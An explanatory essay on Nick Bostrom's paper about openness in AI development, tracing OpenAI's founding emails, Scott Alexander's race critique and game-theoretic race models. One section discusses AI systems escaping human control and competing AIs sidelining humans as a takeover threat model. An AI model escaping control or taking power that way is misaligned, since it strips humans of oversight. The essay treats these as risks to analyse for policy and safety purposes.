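# Nick Bostrom's "Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development"

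## OpenAI's launch, an Oxford–Cambridge research centre and the origin of the paper, 2015–2017

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* is a paper by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. He circulated it in April 2016 and published it in the journal *Global Policy* in May 2017. Bostrom asks whether the world would be better or worse off, especially in the long run, if developers of artificial intelligence (AI) shared somewhat more of their work than they already do. He knew of no earlier academic work that addressed the question directly, and he did not expect a definite answer. He set out to list the relevant considerations and roughly judge the importance of each. His tentative view was that more sharing would mostly help in the near term but could become dangerous once AI systems approach or surpass human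 ability.

A lab can be open about its source code, scientific findings, data, safety techniques, goals and the capabilities of its systems. Bostrom discusses all of these, but he uses "openness" without a further label to mean promptly releasing all relevant source code and platforms into the public domain, and publishing freely on algorithms and scientific insights. This definition leaves out the parameters of a trained model, which are the numbers it learns from data. Publishing those parameters, now called "open weights", differs from openness in Bostrom's sense because a company can release them and still keep back the code and methods that produced them.

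Each kind of openness also comes in degrees. In 2016 researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their work at conferences and posted papers online, sometimes with code, and staff who changed jobs carried ideas with them. Bostrom rated this as high but not maximal openness. A lab could go much further by running webcams and microphones all day so that outsiders could listen in on management meetings, or by hiring out its employees to help other groups with similar problems. He therefore described openness as "a vector with multiple dimensions", meaning that a lab can raise or lower each dimension separately.

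The long-term part of the paper concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all domains. Bostrom had already written a bestselling book on the subject. His main worry is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. He separates the control problem, which is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend, from the political problem, which is how to ensure that the people empowered by advanced AI use it for the common good. Solving one need not solve the other, since a dictator might own a system that obeys him perfectly, and a well-meaning group might build one that does something none of its members wanted. Openness could therefore help with one problem and make the other worse. Much of the dispute that preceded the paper was between people who feared a monopoly and people who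 feared a loss of control.

### The research centre

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a Boston organisation that works on risks from powerful technologies, awarded $1.5 million (about £1 million) for a joint research centre between Bostrom's institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. It was the largest award in a programme that drew nearly 300 applicants and gave out nearly $7 million, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015). The centre, which Bostrom directed, became known as the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre (SAIRC).

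The applicants' summary appears on the funder's website, where Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*, lists the centre's work. They proposed to develop policies that governments and industry leaders could adopt to reduce the long-term risks of AI and increase its benefits. Citing nuclear fission, they argued for starting early because policy for past technologies of that size had often come after the technology was in use, and safety strategies for superintelligence might take decades to put in place. Kumar lists Bostrom's openness paper, dated April 2016, first among the centre's publications, ahead of a draft by the philosopher Toby Ord on the development of the atomic bomb. According to the page, the Governance of AI Program, which Bostrom directed with the political scientist Allan Dafoe, later grew out of the centre and became its primary research programme.

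Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, helped to fund the grant programme, but his share of the centre's money is unknown. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) credits only Musk in its headline, but its text names two funders, Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project (a grant-making organisation). The Oxford Martin School and Kumar name the same two, and none of these sources gives the split. Five months later Musk co-founded OpenAI, and Bostrom, the centre's director, was about to examine its best-known policy, openness.

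### OpenAI's case for openness

That company was OpenAI, which launched on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit research lab with Musk and the investor Sam Altman as co-chairs. The messages in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* show how the plan took shape. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. In June he proposed a lab that would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", a distributed future that seemed safest to him. Under his proposal, the founders would keep discussing which work to open-source and which to hold back. In November he planned bylaws that would require board approval before the lab released technology that might endanger humanity.

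In public the founders made a simpler case. OpenAI said in its launch statement that it aimed to develop AI in whatever way would probably do the most good for all of humanity, and to make it "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, quoted the statement six days later in *Should AI Be Open?* on Slate Star Codex. The founders feared that if one company had the only powerful AI, that company, or whoever took control of it, could dominate everyone else. They thought that many people with AI of similar strength could keep one another in check. Musk told the journalist Steven Levy, in a remark that Bostrom quotes, that the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI", so that no individual or small group would hold an "AI superpower".

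Levy asked what would happen if a Dr. Evil used OpenAI's work. Altman replied that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and that a large number of AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. This mainly addresses the political problem. Altman also acknowledged that a single dominant AI might go "off the rails", which is a failure of control, but his remedy was to have many other AIs, which works only if they do what people want.

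The launch text was also meant to recruit researchers. "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent," Musk wrote to Altman on 8 December, while the two were redrafting the opening paragraphs. Researchers like to publish, so promising openness was a way for a new lab that paid less than Google to hire them. This makes the launch statement a poor guide to how far the founders meant to take openness, though it does not make the argument about monopoly insincere.

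### Alexander's reply

Alexander thought the founders were worried about the wrong danger. He wrote on Slate Star Codex that if anyone had usable control over the first superintelligence, even Dr. Evil, that would already be more than humanity had a right to expect. He instead imagined a race between Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could destroy the human race, and will test his system for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral does not worry about this and wants to finish first.

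Dr. Amoral wins any fair race, because he skips years of testing. Dr. Good's only hope is that the best researchers see the danger, join his team and build a lead that he can use for safety work. Publishing the team's results removes that lead. If Dr. Good's team works out the basic principles and posts them on the internet, but holds off from building a superintelligence until the safety work is complete, Dr. Amoral can download the results and run them on his supercomputer first. Under full openness, the most careless person with enough hardware therefore determines how fast everyone moves.

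Alexander wrote that how bad this is also depends on how fast AI improves and how hard it is to control. In a "hard takeoff", AI jumps suddenly from well below human level to far above it. He agreed that OpenAI's model makes sense if AI improves slowly and does what people want, because there will then be many roughly equal systems and people can adjust them as they go. He expected otherwise, partly because of how human intelligence evolved. He estimated that it took some twenty million years to get from horned cattle to hominids with spears, but only a few tens of thousands to get from there to nuclear weapons. He suggested that researchers may need a few principles to build an AI as intelligent as a cow, and then only more simulated neurons to go much further. Tests on the cow-level system would then be a poor guide to how its far more capable successor will behave.

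The evolutionary analogy is weak evidence about engineering. As Alexander himself pointed out, natural selection worked under limits that computers do not have, such as the width of the birth canal. The pace of evolution is also no guide to how long the remaining steps will take a research team. But the argument about Dr. Amoral does not depend on a leap within a month. It holds if a careless developer can use the published results to finish before a careful one has completed the tests.

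Alexander also asked what exactly the founders hoped to prevent. He argued that competitors could still beat a dominant company, as Apple and Google had beaten Microsoft after it dominated personal computing. Governments could regulate or break up a company that abused its power. It would take a fast takeoff for a company's AI to outgrow the government before the government could react, and that is when sharing the research is most dangerous. He concluded that none of these harms was comparable to extinction. This is the most contestable step in the post. A tyranny that nobody could ever remove would count as an existential risk under the usual definition, since humanity would permanently lose most of its potential. Somebody who thinks such an outcome likely has reason to take OpenAI's fear more seriously than Alexander did.

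He ended somewhat gloomily. People in the field had told him that competition was intensifying, and OpenAI looked to him like an act of desperation by a Dr. Good who could no longer go slowly. He hoped its leaders had some process for deciding which results not to share too quickly. Altman had outlined such a process in private a month earlier.

### The emails of 2016

Alexander's post reached OpenAI's founders through Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, the London AI lab that Google owned. On 2 January 2016 Hassabis sent Musk an email that congratulated him on a rocket landing, linked to the post and warned him that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" for safety. He wrote that there were good arguments that OpenAI's approach was "actually very dangerous", and he asked for Musk's counter-arguments. Hassabis was not neutral, since the two labs were competing for the same researchers. His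 name is blacked out in the first compilations of the emails, but Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the message in full from the record of the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*.

Musk forwarded the email to his colleagues, and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, answered within the hour without disputing it. He wrote that if a hard takeoff occurs, and if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then a lab that open-sources everything makes things easy for "someone unscrupulous" with an overwhelming amount of hardware. So as the lab got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". Sutskever said the "Open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes".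 Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

In Bostrom's terms, Sutskever treated openness as a temporary policy and kept only the promise to share the benefits. That promise was much harder for outsiders to check than a promise to publish code, because in 2016 OpenAI had not yet built the machine whose benefits it had promised to share.

The exchange became public because Musk later sued. OpenAI (2024) published it as evidence that he had understood the mission did not require the company to open-source artificial general intelligence (AGI). His one-word reply is weak evidence of what he believed he was agreeing to, though he plainly raised no objection. The trial did not settle the matter, because the jury found that he had sued too late, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported.

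A second exchange, also in the *OpenAI Email Archives*, suggests that the founders did not regard the idea as a secret. In March 2016 a fact checker for the magazine *Wired* asked whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, drafted a reply and sent it for approval to Musk, who answered, "Sounds good." Brockman wrote that giving the research away seemed the best approach in the short term, but that in the longer term it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. Either way, the lab would give away the benefits. He repeated the argument that many agents of similar ability could keep a bad actor in check, and added that he would not claim to have all the answers.

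### From draft to journal article

Bostrom's draft followed within weeks. Near the start, he mentions OpenAI as a recently announced initiative that made openness part of its brand. The Future of Humanity Institute published the draft as Technical Report 2016-1, and *Global Policy* published the paper in 2017 (volume 8, issue 2, pages 135–148). The journal version's licence lets anyone reproduce it with proper credit.

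The journal version of May 2017 is close to the report (Bostrom, 2016). The journal moved the references from footnotes into the text and put a short list of policy implications after the abstract. Bostrom still describes OpenAI as "recently announced" in the journal version, so the paper is best read as a response to the situation in the spring of 2016.

In both versions, Bostrom thanks DeepMind's three founders, Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, and a dozen or so others for comments and discussion. There is no record of what the founders told him, and the acknowledgement does not imply that they agreed with him. However, all three had a commercial interest in the subject, and one had privately argued against OpenAI's approach three months before the draft appeared.

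On 2 August 2019 the journal added a correction stating that the work had received funding from the European Research Council. The correction does not mention the Future of Life Institute, which lists the paper among the results of its own grant. Both records may be right, since a paper can draw on more than one grant.

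## What the paper says about the speed of AI progress and the closeness of the race

Bostrom begins with the next few years, where the case for openness is simplest. Software and knowledge about algorithms are non-rival goods, meaning that one person's use doesn't leave less for others. A lab that publishes what it already has lets more people use it at almost no extra cost. He expected the gain to be small because researchers had already put so much in the public domain.

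The effect of openness is harder to judge over a period long enough for new research. Economists since Joseph Schumpeter in 1942 have described a trade-off between wide use of existing ideas and the incentive to invent new ones. Once an idea exists, society gains most if everyone can use it freely. But a company that cannot keep its ideas to itself earns less from them, and may spend less on finding the next one. A rule against trade secrets in AI might therefore spread today's methods faster but lead to fewer new ones.

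### Whether openness speeds up research

Even without secrecy, companies would still have reasons to do research. Doing original work keeps a company's staff skilled enough to understand and use others' discoveries, an ability economists call absorptive capacity. Copying takes time, so an inventor has a head start even after publishing everything, and can sometimes profit from knowing first that something has become possible. The inventor may also own a complementary asset, something the new idea makes more valuable. Bostrom's example is a mining company that finds a way to extract ore it previously could not, and profits from its own deposits even if other companies copy the technique. Openness also helps with recruitment, as OpenAI's founders knew, because publishing builds researchers' reputations.

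With openness, inventors would also not have to negotiate over other people's patents, and labs would waste less effort duplicating one another's work. Bostrom concluded that a general rule of openness, imposed by law or custom, could speed up or slow down progress. A slight slowdown might be worth it for wider use, but a large one would probably do more harm than good.

Bostrom was more confident that openness would speed progress when a single lab chooses to be more open than its commercial interest requires, since other companies can still keep their secrets and so their incentive to invest. He thought the lab's open research would probably speed progress, especially in theory and in methods of production, where it does not compete directly with a commercial product. He cited a counterexample from the economist Gilles Saint-Paul's 2003 growth model. For some parameter values, a philanthropist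 who gives innovations away drives out so much commercial innovation that growth and welfare both fall. Bostrom also assumed that the money a lab gave up by being open would otherwise have gone on consumption, which is doubtful for a lab that funds its research from its own revenue.

Bostrom thought faster progress would be good for systems well short of superintelligence. He pointed to the 1.2 million people who die on the roads each year, many of whom automated vehicles might save, and to consultants' estimates of economic gains worth trillions of dollars a year. He expected job losses to resemble those from earlier automation, which made societies much richer despite hardship for many workers. He worried about autonomous weapons, surveillance and cyberattacks, but basic AI research has so many uses that a lab can rarely publish only the work that helps the beneficial ones. His judgement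 that the balance is positive rests mostly on how past technologies turned out, so he did not simply extend it to superintelligence.

### Arriving sooner

Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year. If superintelligence could greatly reduce the death rate, developing it a year sooner might save tens of millions of people. This matters a great deal on a person-affecting view, which gives special weight to people who already exist. On an impersonal view, which counts well-being equally no matter who has it or when, a delay of a few years is trivial compared with the loss of the whole future, so reducing existential risk comes first.

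Faster AI progress could raise or lower existential risk. With less time to prepare, researchers are less likely to solve the control problem. Bostrom expected safety researchers to share their work in any case, so more openness would mostly speed up other AI research. Safety work may also be harder than other AI research to divide among many people. And in 2016 the safety field was probably growing faster than AI research as a whole, so a delay would have let it catch up somewhat. But if superintelligence removed other dangers, such as engineered pathogens and nuclear war, its earlier arrival would shorten humanity's exposure to them.

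Bostrom gave speed little weight because he doubted that somewhat more openness would change the arrival date of advanced AI by much. This reasoning works better on the impersonal view, where he could not tell whether speed helps or harms, than on a view that favours existing people. If arriving a year sooner would save tens of millions of lives, arriving a month sooner would save several million. He accepted as much in his conclusion, where he called faster progress an especially important consideration for anyone who strongly favours existing people. In a footnote he added that such a person might even welcome a closer race, since it could spread the benefits more widely, and getting some share of a vast fortune matters far more to an individual than getting a large one.

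Ten years later, Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) put numbers on the person-affecting side. It compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Bostrom assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Launching it at once, with a probability *x* of killing everybody, would then raise life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. This threshold depends heavily on the assumed 1,400 years, and drops to 33% if a successful launch gives people only 60 years.

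Superintelligence could also be delayed rather than built now or never. Safety work during the delay can lower the risk, but in the model about 2.5% of people die each year while they wait. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes tables of the best delay for many combinations of assumptions. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months when the risk starts at 20% and 9.4 years when it starts at 50%. Discounting future years of life by 3% a year lengthens these delays to 2.6 and 11.3 years.

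Bostrom then drops the assumption of steady progress in safety. He expects researchers to learn fastest just after AGI exists, when they can study the actual system instead of guessing at its design. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. For many settings, the best policy, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to move quickly to AGI and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment.

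One way to get that pause is for the leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because it needs no enforcement and ends when a rival catches up, though he notes that strong competition leaves less time for it. So even on the view most favourable to speed, he had a reason to want the leader to be far enough ahead to pause. He left the impersonal analysis for later work, so the 2026 paper does not replace his earlier judgement about existential risk.

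### The argument about a close race

The leader's margin had already been at the centre of the openness paper. Bostrom feared a race dynamic, in which competition to be first leads developers to accept more risk for more speed. His argument runs as follows:

1. Shared algorithms narrow the leader's margin. If everybody has the same code, only computing power and data still separate the developers. This assumes that much of the leader's advantage lies in its algorithms, and that rivals can quickly put published work to use. A company that owned most of the world's computing power might lose little by publishing its code.

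2. A narrow margin removes the option to pause. Suppose that designing, installing and testing the controls takes six months after the rest of the system works. A developer that is two months ahead cannot do this without giving up its lead to somebody less careful. This assumes that some control work has to wait for the finished system, and that the rival will not stop as well. For a wider margin to help, the leader must also be willing to spend it on safety.

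3. A narrow margin removes the option to use a safe but slower system. If a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer far ahead can accept the handicap. It might need to do so only until it finds a better method, or until it has secured a global agreement against more dangerous systems. This assumes that safety costs performance, and that performance decides who prevails.

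4. With many rivals, at least one is likely to go ahead without adequate safeguards. This assumes that developers differ in how careful they are and cannot enforce an agreement. If each had an independent one-in-ten chance of going ahead, the chance that somebody would is 27% with three rivals and 65% with ten.

Bostrom's conclusion holds if even one of the two lost options matters. A close race would do little harm in this way if developers could finish all the control work in advance and that work did not reduce performance. Nobody knew in 2016 whether either condition was true, and Bostrom did not claim to know. He argues that a lead is valuable insurance and that openness reduces that lead.

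### Racing to the Precipice

Three years before the draft, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled such a race mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and some maximum *µ*. It then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions lower its score, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

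A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, the teams do not care who wins, and if it is 1, they regard a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. When nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every team has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing raises its expected payoff by *s* × *e*. But its AI is also more likely to fail if it wins, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or at total safety if that exceeds 1. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises.

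Teams behave differently if they know more. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak and is careful if it is strong. If everybody knows everything, the leading team looks only at its lead over the second team, *Δ*, and chooses a safety level of *Δ*/*e*, again up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, it accepts an 80% chance of disaster. The formulas give these overall risks when enmity is 1:

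| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *µ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *µ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

These results are for chosen settings and don't measure how likely a real disaster is. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowledge increases the risk. A team that knows nothing cannot tell whether cutting corners would win it the race. If teams know only their own strength, the danger comes from weak winners, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too. But if teams also know one another's strength, two strong teams will both cut corners when they are close. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and *µ* = 1, however, the risk is lower when everybody knows everything (42%) than when each team knows only its own strength (56%). Extra teams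 can also reduce the risk when each knows only its own strength and capability matters a lot, because the winner is then less likely to be weak.

Bostrom cites the model in a footnote for the point that transparency about capabilities could worsen the race even if it taught nobody how to build anything. Sharing code, by contrast, brings the teams' capabilities closer together, which a smaller *µ* can represent. In the table, halving *µ* raises the risk for two teams in every column. However, the model fixes the number of teams in advance, so it cannot show that openness would bring in more of them. It also makes the smallest lead decisive, which pushes close rivals to take extreme risks.

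### Later race models

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager relaxed that last assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). In their model of two states, a better score only raises the chance of winning, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how much a small lead matters. When a small lead decides the race, the model reproduces the earlier result. When luck plays a larger part, cutting corners helps less, and the benefit of knowledge outweighs the harm because states that learn they are far apart compete less hard. In their main example, where enmity is high (0.9), public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above about 6. The danger when states don't know even their own capabilities is never greater than when each state knows only its own.

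Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the Americans that the two countries were close in space technology, and they hurried to catch up. The Americans also raced to build long-range missiles because they wrongly thought they were far behind. In 1961 they had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, so better information might have calmed them. Because these examples were hand-picked, they cannot test the model, but they do show that secrecy can intensify a race too. Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that a race is more dangerous when either the loser's or the winner's carelessness can cause a disaster, rather than the winner's alone. This supports Bostrom's worry about having many developers near the front.

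A wide lead is not always safer. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that a state that is behind will wait to use a risky technology until it catches up, provided that the rivals are only moderately hostile or the state behind is not very capable. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version of this model showed risk rising with the gap when enmity is high, presumably because the state that is behind has more reason to gamble. Narrowing the gap between such rivals might therefore reduce the danger, contrary to what Bostrom's argument suggests.

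Other work questions whether rivals must race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. It argues that the gains from winning may be smaller than people think, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models two countries that choose between racing and a moratorium, and concludes that self-interest could favour the moratorium. In this model, a country that loses a race that ends safely still gets part of the benefit, so the result depends heavily on the size of the winner's advantage. If these arguments are right, coordination is easier than Bostrom feared, though each additional rival would still make it harder, as he argued.

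The most direct challenge comes from the economist Gan (2026), whose *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models labs that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. Adding labs makes each of them race harder, as Bostrom would expect. In the main example, two labs use 11% of their computing power for this research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With three labs, the figures are 50% and 75%, and with four, they are 95% and 81%. A common rule for three labs would cut the chance of catastrophe to 6% and lengthen the final period of development from 18 months to 69. The 18 months and the 75% come from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not estimates.

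But Gan also finds that complete openness would slow the labs to the pace of the common rule. If every lab publishes its findings on capabilities immediately, they all work from the same frontier and none can get ahead, so research no longer improves a lab's chance of winning the prize. Each lab also has to take into account the full danger that its work adds to the shared frontier. This is similar to Schumpeter's point about lost incentives, except that here less research makes the world safer. Bostrom discussed that incentive when he asked whether openness speeds up progress, but did not apply it to his argument about the race.

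Gan's result requires every lab to publish everything immediately. He points out that a delay before publication would give the publishing lab a head start, that labs would be tempted to keep some research private, and that foreign rivals could use the findings too. In his scenario, all the labs also finish at the same moment, so a careless rival like Alexander's Dr. Amoral cannot finish first. If one lab published its research, as OpenAI proposed to do in 2015, while its rivals kept theirs secret, the race would continue and Bostrom's argument would still apply.

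## What the paper says about power, outside scrutiny and each kind of openness

A close race makes it harder to pause for safety, but also harder for one developer to take all the power. Musk made the
second point in his founding argument for OpenAI, and Bostrom accepts it within limits. He thinks openness may let more people's preferences influence the future. The value of that depends partly on who would otherwise be in charge and what they would want.

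### Who gains from shared algorithms

Openness also affects what kind of group is likely to gain the most influence. If everybody has the same algorithms, computing power matters more. Anyone with money can buy it, many countries have some, and governments can control it to a degree. Influence over the future would then roughly follow existing wealth and power.

Breakthroughs in algorithms are much less predictable. Bostrom thought a single company or a few individuals were more likely to make a critical discovery than to acquire most of the world's computing power. So people have a reason to favour openness if they would rather leave advanced AI to existing governments, elites and ordinary people than to whichever lab happens to succeed. He was less sure about data because it was unclear which kind would matter most.

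This reasoning assumes that hardware is the bottleneck. If the world instead already has more than enough computing power for superintelligence (a "hardware overhang") and lacks only one idea, a small group can win by finding it, because openness has given everybody all the other ideas. Under complete secrecy, each group would have to find every idea itself, which favours large groups.

Bostrom illustrates the point in an endnote with a model that he calls "too simple to be realistic". Building the AI takes *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. A lone researcher who works for *y* years has a probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*) of finding a particular idea, and *p*^*k* of finding them all. A group of *n* researchers who pool their findings has a probability *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*) of finding a particular idea, and *q*^*k* of finding them all. The group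 is therefore (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher.

With *r* = 0.01 and one year of work, a lone researcher has a 1% chance of finding one missing idea and a group of ten has a 9.5% chance, a ratio of about 9.6. If three ideas are missing, the lone researcher's chance of finding all three is about one in a million and the group's is about one in 1,160, a ratio of about 875.

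A group has an advantage over people working separately because its members pool their ideas. If one idea is missing, ten people working separately are together as likely to find it as a group of ten, since any of them might. If three are missing, the group is almost 90 times as likely to succeed as the ten separate people, because each of them would have to find all three alone. Openness removes most of this advantage by letting everybody pool their ideas.

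But even with one idea missing, the group of ten is far more likely to succeed than any particular individual, so openness helps small groups to win only if there are many of them. The ratio of 875 also depends on the short period. After a hundred years of work it would be about 4, although the group would still usually finish earlier. The model leaves out differences in talent, the difficulty of coordinating a large team, and the fact that one idea often leads to another. Its most serious omission is computing power, because someone who has the last idea but can't afford to run the system doesn't win. Bostrom did not know whether hardware or software would be the bottleneck, so he called the effect on existing powers ambiguous.

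### Why a singleton might be worth having

Openness also makes a singleton less likely, which Bostrom counts as a drawback. A singleton is a world order with one coordinated decision-making agency at the highest level. The alternative is a multipolar outcome, in which several independent powers hold advanced AI. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), Bostrom explained that a singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everybody follows and enforces. It could leave room for many groups with different goals, as a liberal democracy does. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races.

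Wanting a singleton is therefore different from wanting one group to rule. An elected world government would be a singleton but not the rule of a few. The reverse is also possible, as in a world divided among five dictators.

In the openness paper, Bostrom describes two dangers of a multipolar world. One is that attack may prove easier than defence. He imagines a microorganism that is cheap to engineer and could devastate the natural environment, while protection against it remains prohibitively expensive. If many independent actors can make it, somebody will probably release it eventually, whether by accident, in a war or as blackmail. If each actor had a one-in-a-thousand chance of releasing it each year, the chance of a release within ten years would be about 5% with five actors and 63% with a hundred. Nobody knows whether any future technology will make attack so much easier than defence,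 but a world without global coordination would have no good way to respond if one did.

The other danger concerns digital minds, AI systems that might have well-being of their own. Their owners could copy them cheaply, and would profit from making more until one more copy, working as hard as it could, earned only enough to pay for its electricity and hardware. A country that passed laws to protect them might lose the work to a more permissive one, since software moves easily. The result could be a vast population living at subsistence level. This would not be a problem if the most competitive programs were also the happiest or the most morally valuable, but Bostrom saw no reason to be confident of that.

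A singleton has dangers of its own, which Bostrom had set out in 2005. When one country adopts a ruinous system, others can overtake it, its people can leave, and its neighbours can show that something better is possible. A bad singleton would have no neighbours to check it in these ways, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever. "Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development" covers these dangers in much less detail.

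The omission matters because one plausible route to a singleton is that one developer gains a decisive lead and stops everyone else from catching up. Secrecy makes that more likely, so it raises the chance of a singleton partly by raising the chance that a small group will control it. The other main route is an agreement, which Bostrom thought might be easier to reach if few actors held advanced AI at first. He judged that the political effects of a closer race would, on balance, increase existential risk. That judgment is more convincing if a singleton would probably come from an agreement rather than conquest, but he did not estimate how likely either was.

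### Would many AIs keep one another in check?

One hopeful argument for openness is that a close race would help with the control problem. If many AIs have similar abilities, those still under human control may be able to contain one that escapes it. Bostrom considered this argument "quite problematic" for several reasons.

Competition among AIs would not necessarily benefit humans. Constant competition among modern humans did little to help the other human species that lived alongside them. A balance of power among AIs might also end suddenly if one AI or a coalition made a technological breakthrough.

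The AIs might also share a flaw. Suppose ten systems each have a 10% chance of escaping control. The chance that all ten escape is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but it could be as high as one in ten if they all have the same defect. Openness makes shared defects more likely because it lets labs use the same code instead of writing their own. Open weights could also spread copies of the same trained system. But openness probably increases the number of developers, so Bostrom could not say whether it would make AIs more or less diverse overall.

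Systems that work properly on their own can still cause trouble together. Bostrom's example is the Flash Crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes as trading algorithms reacted to one another. Those programs were much simpler than AIs that can plan and perhaps coordinate in ways humans cannot.

He also asked what the hopeful argument would require. Perhaps AIs with the same design can still restrain one another if their goals differ. A single developer would have little reason to build an AI that worked for somebody else, but separate developers would naturally give their AIs different goals. Those AIs might then compete to offer people good deals, as companies do.

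But companies do this under laws that a state enforces. Bostrom thought that without a state strong enough to regulate the AIs, the world might look more like seventeenth-century Europe, with the AIs as the great powers and humans as small principalities hoping to join the winning side. Having many AIs may still help, but his replies show that the benefit depends on diverse designs and strong institutions, and publishing code does not guarantee either.

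### What outsiders can contribute

Openness could also help with the control problem by letting more people examine the work. Outsiders who can see a system can make it more capable as well as safer, but Bostrom suggested two reasons to think that safety would benefit more.

Bostrom's first argument is that developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capabilities. They will usually see a system fail at a task it cannot do, but a system with a hidden danger may seem fine for a long time. If developers are too optimistic, this will distort their beliefs about safety most, so outside critics can help most there. Bostrom compared this to the dispute over experiments that make flu viruses more transmissible, where flu researchers did the work and epidemiologists from a neighbouring field debated whether it was wise. He offered the argument as speculation and had no data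 on how often outsiders catch problems that insiders miss.

His other reason is that safety is a public good. A company's staff have strong private reasons to improve its product, while outside researchers and their funders may care relatively more about everybody's safety. But outsiders have private motives too, and may find work on capabilities more fun or a better way to show off their skill. And if a lab is unusually altruistic, involving outsiders could dilute its concern for safety. Bostrom warns that most groups probably think of themselves as unusually altruistic, so this exception could easily become an excuse for secrecy.

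Open collaboration might change how people design AI. Contributors to open-source projects often build in small steps on existing work. This could make systems more modular, but it could also lead contributors to miss a better overall design. Bostrom could not tell whether this would make AI easier or harder to control, so he gave it little weight.

Openness about capabilities gives society time to prepare. If people know what AI can do and what developers expect next, they can forecast risks better and put more money into safety when it is most needed. Governments would also know when to step in, so they would be more likely to nationalise a leading project. Whether that is good depends on who would control the project otherwise. Openness about code makes nationalisation less likely, because it spreads the technology across many countries and leaves less for any one government to seize.

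More public attention is not always an improvement. Bostrom noted that technocrats might point to Europe's debates over genetically modified crops and prefer to inform only selected experts, while supporters of direct democracy would reply that the decision is too important to leave to programmers, executives and officials. He did not choose between them. In the race model, knowing rivals' capabilities can also lead developers to take more risks. On balance, he cautiously judged that wider foresight would help with the political problem.

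Most of these benefits do not require a lab to publish its code. It can tell the public about its plans and capabilities and invite selected researchers to test its systems. In his policy summary, Bostrom recommended this kind of partial openness, in which outsiders contribute to safety work and supervise a project's plans and goals.

### A promise that a lab can take back

The case against publishing code is also weaker when advanced AI is far away. What a lab publishes today would probably spread by the final stage of the race even if the lab didn't publish it, so secrecy would not preserve anyone's lead. A lab could therefore be open at first, while openness is useful and does little harm, and become closed later. Sutskever described a similar plan to Musk in January 2016.

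Bostrom pointed out that a lab which can close whenever it likes has not promised anything. One of the main reasons to favour openness was to prevent a monopoly, but a monopoly becomes a danger just when the lab plans to stop sharing, so rivals who expect this have no reason to relax.

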